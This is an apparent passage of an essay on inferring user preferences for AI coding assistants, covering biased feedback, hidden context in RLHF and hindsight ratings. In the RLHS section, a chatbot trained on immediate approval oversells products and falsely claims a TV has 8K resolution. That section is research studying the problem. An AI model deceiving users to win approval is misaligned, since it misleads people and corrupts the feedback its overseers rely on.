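In the new version, OpenAI added guidance on how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, which could allow an assistant to bring up the testing rule that C wrote in March. OpenAI also changed its guidance on controlling side effects from a fixed rule to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little practical difference.

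Anthropic gives its Claude models similar guidance in its January 2026 constitution. It asks Claude to look past the immediate request to the goals behind it, while respecting people's right to make decisions within their own purview. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests. But if someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. Claude should also point out when a plan looks mistaken, then respect the person's decision.

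Mowshowitz thinks the two companies differ mainly in method, since OpenAI relies on rules of action and Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. On a choice like the script, both would probably have the assistant mention the cost and then comply. Both also limit how far it can change the default. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to depart from what the user asked for without permission, and OpenAI's 2025 version told models to stay within the agreed scope even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest. Starting on a careful version is therefore easiest to justify when the request leaves the question open, as "merge these two lists" does, rather than when the user has asked for "just something quick, no tests".

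Neither company's guidance settles when a cost is large enough to mention or how often to mention it, and the calculation suggests that these decisions matter most. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. The models also don't always follow the guidance. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

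### Matching the response to the user

An assistant often learns enough from the request and the project to tailor its response to the user. The table suggests a first response to each user in the running example.

| What the assistant can see | First response |
|---|---|
| The script runs once on copies of the data, and the user will delete it on Friday (A) | Comply |
| The user has a deadline today and has already mentioned the missing tests (B) | Comply |
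| The user wrote a rule requiring tests, and nothing urgent is happening (C) | Ask whether to keep to the rule or make an exception |
| The code is going into a maintained system, and the user hasn't mentioned tests (D) | Mention the 20 hours later and the 5 hours now |
| The user knows the cost but says the code probably won't last (E or G) | Ask what happened to similar scripts |
| The user knows the cost and simply cares less about next year (F) | Comply |
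| The script will run every night on live data (H) | Start on the careful version and say so |
| A booking site would expose customers' details (the shop owner) | Decline to publish it until the problem is fixed |

The assistant refuses only the shop owner, whose request puts customers at risk, so the refusal isn't paternalistic. H's script could also affect customers, so the assistant should keep the welcome emails switched off until someone has tested them, even if H insists on the quick version. In the other cases, a user who understands the cost and still wants the shortcut should get it.

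## Why records of choices cannot by themselves separate preference from bias

An assistant talking to one developer can ask about the deadline or point out the missing tests. A company that trains an assistant on millions of accepted and rejected scripts mostly can't ask the developers what they wanted, so it has to infer their preferences from their choices.

Researchers use the term preference inference for working out what people want from their choices, or inverse reinforcement learning when the choices form a sequence of actions. They assume a model of how preferences lead to choices, then look for the preferences that best explain the record. The usual model is noisy rationality, in which people tend to pick the option they value more but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. In a common version, someone who values the careful script one unit more than the quick one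 picks it 73% of the time, and someone who values it two units more picks it 88% of the time. An observer who sees someone pick the careful script 73% of the time can therefore infer that they value it one unit more.

This method fails when people consistently err in the same direction. User D accepts every untested script because D never looks for tests, and someone using the method would conclude that D strongly prefers untested code.

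### Four explanations of user C

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how little choices alone establish about what a person prefers. They describe a person as a reward and a planner. The reward is a score for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases. They suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data couldn't help.

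User C refuses the script a week ahead and accepts it on the day. At least four combinations of reward and planner produce that behaviour:

| What C wants | How C chooses | How an assistant would help |
|---|---|---|
| To spend as few hours as possible | Gives everything after today half weight | Encourage the careful version |
| To refuse the script a week ahead and accept it on the day | Perfectly rationally | Supply the script on the day |
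| To spend as many hours as possible | Pursues the opposite of what C wants, with the same half weight | Waste C's time |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Nothing it does matters |

The general proof is that for any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward. C, for example, might want only to collect stamps and be very bad at it. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, and an assistant that acts on a guess about the reward risks at least half of the worst loss that any policy could cause.

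This problem is deeper than the one Heidhues and Strack found with deadlines, because there the observer knew that the person followed the β, δ model.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Three of the four explanations look contrived, so it is tempting to choose the simplest and move on. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

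1. Running a planner on its reward reproduces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
2. The contrived explanations need little more than that description. For the "perfectly rational" C, the program lists what C does and awards one point for doing it. These explanations are therefore among the shortest available.
3. Turning the sensible explanation into its opposite takes two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. The C who wants to waste time is almost exactly as simple as the C who wants to save it.

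They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify where a person goes wrong and by how much. Even without this conjecture, the third step shows that simplicity doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

One could avoid the result by inventing a programming language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but choosing that language would require already knowing which explanation is sensible.

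People still judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. One might be that people generally want less tedious work. Another might be that a plan someone keeps making is evidence of what they want. The working standard depends on this second assumption to count C's repeated reversals as a mistake. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but neither could have come from a record of clicks.

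Seeing how someone reached a decision can also help separate preference from bias. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The call is consistent with both explanations, but we could tell them apart by seeing whether she was working out the odds or studying Bob's behaviour, as long as we interpreted her thoughts correctly. A developer's messages to an assistant provide a little of this evidence, which a log of clicks leaves out.

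### What a known bias leaves open

Suppose the observer does have the right model and even knows that C's β is 0.5. The observer can count the hours but doesn't know how unpleasant C finds them. On the day, C accepts scripts like this one 73% of the time, so the saving must be worth one unit more to C than half the later cost. A saving of 5 units and a later cost of 8 would fit (5 − 4 = 1), but so would a saving of 1.5 and a later cost of 1 (1.5 − 0.5 = 1).

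Without present bias, C would usually refuse in the first case, comparing 5 with 8, and usually accept in the second, comparing 1.5 with 1. We can't tell from the record which case C is in, however long the record gets.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. For almost any task that ends after a limited number of steps, even unlimited data from that one task, with the person's discounting modelled correctly, cannot determine what the person would choose if they discounted differently. Applying the long-run criterion requires knowing this, because the criterion sets β to 1.

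Records from a second date can settle this example. If C chooses a week ahead, β halves both sides, so C would accept about 18% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second. But this works only if the observer is right about β.

### Building biases into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to supply the missing assumptions. It added false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting to the model of how people choose. Its simulated people walk around a small grid looking for lunch. Alice, who is naive about her impatience, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth, who is sophisticated (she foresees her impatience), takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

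Evans and colleagues' program computes how likely the observed walk would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs and discount rates, and gives more weight to those that explain it best. In one test, someone ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency implies that this person prefers doughnuts, but the program gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café.

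The researchers showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of the answers favoured the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to both the program's figure and an even split. In another experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café before, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Participants without that background more often suggested a false belief or a plain preference, for example that the walker didn't know about a closer doughnut shop. The walk alone didn't give participants enough information to choose between something like D's ignorance and C's present bias.

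The method works only if its list of possible biases includes the person's real one. Agreement with human judges shows only that the program was built on the same assumptions they hold, since there was no real Alice to ask. Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than human guesses.

### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, rather than listing biases in advance. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

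The researchers tested the methods on 12 kinds of simulated people navigating grids, and scored each method by how much of the possible reward an assistant would earn by acting on what it had inferred. Averaged over all 12, the method with some known goals scored about 90%, the one that assumed near-rationality 86%, the one that assumed noisy rationality 80%, and the one that assumed perfect rationality 67%. When the researchers didn't start the network close to rational, the score fell to about 3%.

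The simulated people most like C were naive, impatient and somewhat random. For them, the method with known goals scored 98.5%, while the method that assumed near-rationality scored 76%, no better than treating their errors as noise, which scored 77%. So learning a bias like C's worked well only when the researchers already knew what the person wanted in some cases. The neural network also introduced errors, scoring about 87% on perfectly rational simulated people, compared with 98% for an exact planning model. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach would need better networks, and they didn't test it on real people.

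More recent work has tried other assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers what someone wants while they are still learning to get it, assuming that their choices improve over time. This could suit D, who may start checking for tests after a bad experience. It suits C less well, because if C drops the tests year after year, the method could lead to the inference that C wants to drop them.

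Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, examine what an observer can learn from actions alone. Suppose 40% of a developer's quick scripts fail, but the developer notices only half of the failures. This developer will learn and choose exactly like an attentive one whose scripts fail 20% of the time. An observer that sees only the choices can do no better than guess which developer it is watching, however long it watches.

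Biechy and colleagues show that intervening can help identify confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. If an option keeps failing, an unbiased person abandons it, while a strongly biased person keeps choosing it. In simulations, this separated the two types within 16 to 27 rounds. Real users would hardly tolerate 16 failures in a row, and the researchers would forbid faking them. The test also concerns how people perceive results, so it doesn't show whether someone like C discounts future costs too steeply.

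### When more use means less benefit

Companies also look at how much people use a product. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

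In their model, a user of an online platform has an impulsive system and a reflective one. The user looks at one item after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective system, while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- *s* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
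- *m* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system, which then moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective system stays interested for 1/(1 − *s*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive system then keeps the user there for another *m*/(1 − *m*) items, each of which wastes *W*. The net benefit of a visit is therefore

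(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *s*) − *m* · *W*/(1 − *m*)

With *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, the company would see the following:

| Content | *s* | *m* | Average items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

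The first two changes each raise use from 5 items to 6, but one helps the user and the other harms them. If the company keeps making the content more moreish, use rises until the user sees that visits aren't worth it and quits.

Content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable, so moreishness isn't always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most-used content is not the most beneficial, it is either more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. An example of the second case is a long series of tutorials where one short video would do. A coding assistant could similarly supply quick fixes that each create the need for another.

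The model assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the user's real ones. The long-run criterion makes a similar assumption when it favors C's plan over C's choice, and Rizzo and Whitman would object to both for the same reason. Without the model's assumption, the table shows two systems with different preferences, and nobody can say that the moreish content made the user worse off.

### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

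A wrong model of bias can do more harm than no model. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A system that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

The six users show how this could happen with present bias. Suppose a system somehow has the weight each user gave the later cost, but treats every user as having C's β of 0.5. To undo the supposed bias, it doubles every weight and compares the result with the 5 hours saved.

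| User | Later cost as the user weighs it | After "correction" | What the system infers the user wants | Right by the working standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 4 hours | Quick script | Yes |
| B | 4.5 hours | 9 hours | Careful version | No |
| C | 4 hours | 8 hours | Careful version | Yes, if the reversal keeps happening |
| D | 0 hours | 0 hours | Quick script | No |
| E | 4 hours | 8 hours | Careful version | No |
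| F | 4 hours | 8 hours | Careful version | No |

The system is right about two of the six. If it had taken every choice at face value, it would have been right about four. The correction fixes C's case but wrongly overrides the choices of B, E and F. It doesn't help D, who never considered the cost and so gave it zero weight, which doubling leaves at zero.

A more cautious approach treats choices as less reliable without claiming to know the bias. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied how rational a system should assume people to be. Suppose a user clicks on a script that is really one unit worse for them. At a rationality level of 1, the system assigns such a slip a 27% chance. At a level of 5, it assigns a chance under 1%, so it infers with near certainty that the user wanted that script. In simulations, overestimating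 people's rationality did more harm than underestimating it, because a low setting leaves the system uncertain. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting the level by observing how well people pursue a goal the researchers already know.

No setting works for D, though, because D picks the worse of two options every time, and random noise makes people do that no more than half the time.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that lowering the weight of every judgement in situations where bias is likely also discards the judgements of people who avoided the bias. If a company trusted all ratings of untested scripts less, it would lose the ratings from the few people who noticed that the tests were missing.

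Systems that learn from comparisons also need an assumption about what people are comparing. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of two short clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet and one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The usual model adds up what happens during each clip, so it predicts that people will prefer the first, where the car is still undamaged. They propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were, including the situation they leave the car in. This model better predicted real people's choices in a simple grid game.

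A quick script can be like the first car because it works today and causes trouble later. If raters judge only what they can see, but the company assumes they have also considered next year, it will take their approval as evidence that next year's work doesn't matter. Knox and colleagues prefer a model in which people can recognise a good decision, but the shop owner can't do that with code.

A system that mistakes a legitimate preference for a bias may also gain a reason to take the choice away. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system designed to satisfy someone's preferences will predict better results from overriding that person if it models them as pursuing those preferences badly. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet account for self-determination. If the system has classed B as present-biased, B can't easily correct it by insisting on the quick script, because the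 system would predict the same insistence from a present-biased person.

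## Collecting feedback that keeps errors out of training

To tell whether a user like B is biased, a company has to collect other information alongside clicks, because choices alone, however many there are, can't separate preference from error. It would need some of that information even if users never made mistakes, because an assistant can also learn the wrong lesson from correct approvals.

### When every approval is right but the lesson is wrong

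Suppose a company collects 100 comparisons between a quick script and a careful one, each from a different user, and all 100 users choose well. In 70 of the comparisons the project is throwaway, and the user picks the quick script because it saves a net 3 hours, as it does for A. In the other 30 the code will last, and the user picks the careful version because the quick one would lose a net 13 hours.

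The company then fits a reward model to these choices without telling it what each project was for. The quick script won 70% of the time, so it gets the higher score, and the company trains its assistant to write quick scripts for everybody. Compared with writing careful ones for everybody, the average result per task is

0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 13 = 2.1 − 3.9 = −1.8 hours

Giving everyone quick scripts would save time only if more than 81% of projects were throwaway, but the reward model gives them higher scores once the share passes 50%. When the share is between 50% and 81%, training on accurate feedback makes users worse off.

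*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

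"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when preferences depend on context the training method can't see, the usual method ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. With two answers, this is a majority vote. With more, the ranking can depend on which other answers the company included. Suppose 70% of users prefer a quick script, and the 30% with lasting projects prefer a careful one. The company then adds two overlong versions of the careful script. Everybody ranks these below the original, but users with lasting projects still prefer them to the quick script. The quick script wins 70% of its comparisons against each of its three rivals. The careful script wins 30% against the quick script and 100% against each overlong version, an average of about 77%, so it now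 ranks first even though users' preferences haven't changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer is best on average. If the users with lasting projects stood to lose 1 hour instead of 13, they would click the same way, but giving everyone quick scripts would then *gain* an average of 1.8 hours. The method ranks answers correctly if the hidden context affects them all in the same random way, but here a project's lifespan matters far more to the value of the quick script.

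### Recording strength and context

One remedy is to ask how much each user cares. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, had five raters say how much they would pay to receive the better of two answers. The raters gave more than 25,000 judgments and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than picking a winner. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the winners, so the amounts contained information missing from the choices.

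In the example, users who will throw the script away would give up to 3 hours for the quick version, and the others would give up to 13 for the careful one. Averaging those amounts correctly favours the careful version. But writing careful scripts for everyone takes 3 hours from each of the throwaway users, who are 70% of the total, and gives them no benefit. Asking for amounts doesn't help with D either, because D's answer would leave out a cost D doesn't know about.

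Recording each project's purpose and expected lifespan works better. With those facts as input, the reward model can score the quick script highly for a one-off count and poorly for a nightly job. An assistant that matches the script to the project saves an average of 2.1 hours per task compared with writing careful scripts for everyone, and 3.9 hours compared with writing quick ones for everyone. The assistant needs the same facts when it writes the next script, so it has to find them in the request or ask.

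The company should record this context when the user chooses, because it probably can't reconstruct it later. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users in such datasets are unlabelled and may each provide only one comparison, so they can't be sorted into groups afterwards.

The labels don't have to be perfect. If 10% of the projects in each group are mislabeled, the average saving compared with writing careful scripts for everyone falls from 2.1 hours to 1.5. But mistaking a lasting project for a throwaway one wastes 13 hours, while the opposite mistake wastes 3. Even if the company labels every throwaway project correctly, the saving disappears once about 54% of lasting projects are mislabeled. The company should therefore record the user's description along with evidence such as a deletion date or a link to live data.

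Companies won't always know which facts to record. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that can help by giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that something outside the text affected people's judgments. They tested the model on a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two sets without saying which was which. A company could use the same check to find the kinds of coding request where it should start asking about purpose.

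They also suggest choosing answers for which even the low scores are acceptable, which in their tests made a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. For scripts, this would tend to favor the careful version whenever the purpose is unclear. That avoids the 13-hour losses but leaves users who only need a throwaway script worse off.

### Judging advice after seeing the outcome

Context doesn't correct the feedback of someone like D, who hasn't noticed the later drawback. One solution is to ask people for their judgment after they know the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS*, using simulated consequences to avoid a long wait and real harm to people.

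The researchers trained small chatbots to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing online courses. In the shopping version, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. The chatbot knows their features, but the customer has to ask. During training, a larger language model played the customer. It talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy from each, and said which service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it stated this preference right after deciding, while with hindsight feedback it first learned whether the product it had chosen met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

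They scored the results by what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible score was 1.

In one simulated test, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback achieved a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. It had learned to make products sound better than they were. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K resolution, although the listing didn't specify the resolution. Training on hindsight feedback reduced satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the customers' score to 0.18.

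The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, each in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
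|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average score for what people bought | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A company that looked only at the first row would have no reason to prefer either chatbot.

Hindsight helps because it removes the reward for creating false hopes. A customer's immediate rating depends on what they expect from the product, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The simulated outcome comes from the product's real features, so exaggeration can't improve it. For the same reason, the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model to simulate customers and outcomes, the average score was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when they used the larger model.

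The chatbots in the human study used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and those in the simulated tests used the older Llama-2-7B. Today's assistants may be less prone to inventing features, but rewarding them for immediate satisfaction still encourages overselling. The shopping task is also much simpler than software maintenance, because each product either has the required feature or doesn't, and the customer finds out at once.

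Hindsight feedback can also leave out what would have happened if the user had chosen differently. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said the only suitable model cost $950, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model, which met the requirement. Customers in training learned only about the product they had chosen, so training did little to reward the chatbot for mentioning the others. Similarly, a user who learns that a quick script took 20 hours to repair can't judge the choice without knowing that the careful version would have taken 5 extra hours.

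### Why hindsight can't judge the discount rate

Liang and colleagues define what a user wants as the sum of present and future rewards, discounted by a factor γ for each step into the future. γ plays the same role as δ. They take γ as given, so their method can correct a user's beliefs about what will happen but can't determine how much next year ought to matter.

Their mathematics makes this clear. They prove that if an evaluator sees only the next N steps, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

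γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

times the gap between the best and worst possible reward in a single step. Suppose each step is a year and we want to keep that error below a tenth of the gap. With B's discount factor of 0.25, the evaluator needs to see 1 year ahead. With F's 0.5, they need 4 years, and with 0.95 they need 103. This is a worst-case limit, but it shows that we have to choose the discount factor before we can say how much hindsight is enough.

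Showing users simulated outcomes has the same limit as the disclosure test. It may change D's mind, but C and F already knew about the later cost and would still accept. If F rates the script a year later, after doing the repairs, the rating may well be bad, but by then F is an interested party. Neither F's acceptance nor the later rating shows whether F was right to discount.

A company that trains on hindsight therefore has to make this choice itself. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that any method aimed at long-term outcomes must state whose welfare it promotes, over what period and according to which values. The working standard implies using a user's own discount rate for costs that fall on that user, as long as the user is informed and consistent.

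### What users approve of in real conversations

The largest study of approval in real use concerns a different kind of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might "disempower" users by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

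To find out how users felt about such conversations, they classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

This doesn't show that the approvals were errors. A conversation with the potential to disempower someone may do no harm, and a user who asks Claude to write a difficult message may never regret it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. The finding is also weak evidence about code, since fewer than 1% of conversations about software development had even moderate potential to disempower.

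A smaller group of conversations provides better evidence about error because it contained signs that the harm actually happened. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they appeared to have acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that signs of users acting against their values often included expressions of regret. Thumbs-down ratings therefore catch some of the errors that users have recognised, but people who have been misled without knowing it may be among the most satisfied. D, who thinks the script is finished, is in a similar position.

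Raw ratings don't directly determine an assistant's behaviour, however. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Selecting more strongly by its scores didn't change the share of disempowering replies much, so this reward model neither reproduced the preference in the thumbs data nor corrected for it.

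### Luck, delay and missing reports

One problem with waiting for real outcomes is that luck can distort people's feedback. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to judge others' medical decisions and gambles after telling them everything the decision maker had known and how things had turned out. The outcome affected their ratings of the decisions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the medical experiments with 692 people and found a large effect, roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

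Outcome bias would make E's reasonable bet look foolish whenever the code survived, and it can also make bad bets look good. Suppose a kind of script saves 5 hours but has a 40% chance of requiring 20 hours of extra work next year, for an average loss of 3 hours. A year later, 60% of users have saved 5 hours and had no trouble, and if everyone judges by their own outcome, those users will vote for the script. This is the same pooling problem as before, except that the votes differ because of luck rather than the project's purpose.

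Feedback should record how many hours each user gained or lost instead of the user's verdict. If six users each gain 5 hours and four each lose 15, the average is a loss of 3 hours, which correctly shows that the group lost time overall. A company can use such averages to estimate how often a kind of script stays in use and how many hours it loses users. To judge one person's decision, the company should show reviewers only what that person knew at the time, not the outcome.

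Reports can also be missing. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer, then asks again when a related email suggests they may have acted on it. It recorded 182 conversations from eight people over two weeks, but only 71 (39%) received both ratings. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it no longer existed. The study is too small to show how often people change their minds, and the second rating came on average only 44 hours after the first, which is far too soon to learn about maintenance needed next year.

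A response rate of 39% can leave the main question unanswered. Suppose a company asks 100 users whether their script is still in use after a year, and 39 reply and 10 of them say yes. The survival rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 61 scripts survived, to 71%, if all of them did. The break-even rate is 25%, so the company still doesn't know whether the shortcut is worthwhile.

The users who reply are also not a random group. Suppose 20 scripts in 100 cause trouble, and 80% of the users with trouble write in but only 10% of the others do. The company would hear from 16 unhappy users and 8 happy ones, and conclude that two thirds of the scripts fail. It can avoid much of this bias by choosing a random sample of scripts on the day users accept them, then following up on every one. With the user's permission, it can also check automatically whether a file still exists.

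Delay is harder to avoid, because within a year the company will have replaced the model that wrote the script. Year-old reports are still useful for estimating how much time untested scripts take up later, but training needs faster signals. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts several user behaviours at different known delays, instead of a single immediate reaction. For scripts, these could include whether the user deletes the file within a week and whether a second person edits it within three months. The company would need to check that these early signs predict the hours people spend a year later.

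### A procedure for scripts

**At the choice.** For every comparison, the company should record the facts that it can get from the request and the project without bothering the user:

- the options the user saw, with an estimate of the hours each would take now and later
- the script's purpose, expected lifespan and any deletion date, noting whether these come from the user or from the project itself
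- any deadline, and who will maintain the code
- whether the user knew about the later cost before accepting, either because they raised it or because the assistant did
- any standing rule of the user's own that the choice breaks

It should also ask a small random sample of users how likely they think the code is to still be in use in a year, and how many hours they would spend today to avoid the later work. The sample should be small because asking everyone would take more time than it saved.

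The company should follow up the same sample on the planned deletion date and again after a year. Whoever maintains the code by then, possibly a colleague who never saw the original choice, should report whether it is still in use and how many hours it has taken. The user should see a copy of the original request, because people find it hard to remember what they asked for and why, and then answer this question: "Was there anything about the later cost that you didn't know when you accepted?" Asking whether they are happy with the script would mostly measure whether they had been lucky.

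Privacy limits what a company can collect. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept browsing records on each participant's computer and asked permission to share only those from the period between the conversation and the later event. A coding assistant could similarly ask to check one file on one date without monitoring the whole project.

**Before training.** The company can then decide how to use each approval:

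| What the record shows | What to do with the approval |
|---|---|
| The user knew the later cost and had good grounds for accepting it (A, B or E) | Keep it, and condition on lifespan, deadline and risk |
| The user knew the cost and consistently cares less about next year (F) | Keep it as evidence of what F wants, but not of what other users want |
| The user didn't know about the cost (D) | Drop it, and use D's answer after hearing about the cost |
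| The user badly underestimated the chance of the cost (G) | Drop it, and ask again with the measured survival rate |
| The choice broke the user's own plan once (C) | Down-weight it |
| The user keeps breaking the same plan and nothing else has changed (C) | Drop it, and use the choice C makes in advance |
| Other people will bear some of the cost (H) | Count it only for H's own share, and ask the others about theirs |
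| Nobody recorded whether the user knew | Down-weight it |

Down-weighting uncertain comparisons works only if the company also has better evidence. Suppose it has 100 comparisons from lasting projects in which nobody recorded what the user knew, and the quick script won 80. Giving each one a fifth of its normal weight changes nothing by itself, because the quick script still wins 80% of the time. Suppose the company also has 50 comparisons from informed users with similar projects, and the quick script won 15 of those. If all the comparisons count equally, the quick script wins 95 out of 150, or 63%. If the uncertain ones count a fifth as much, it wins a weighted 31 out of 70, or 44%, and the reward model learns to prefer the careful version.

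The company must also apply the same rules to rejections. Some users turn down a quick script because they don't realise that they will delete it on Friday, or because they greatly overestimate the work of repairing it. If the company removed uninformed approvals and kept uninformed rejections, it would train the assistant to write careful scripts for people like A.
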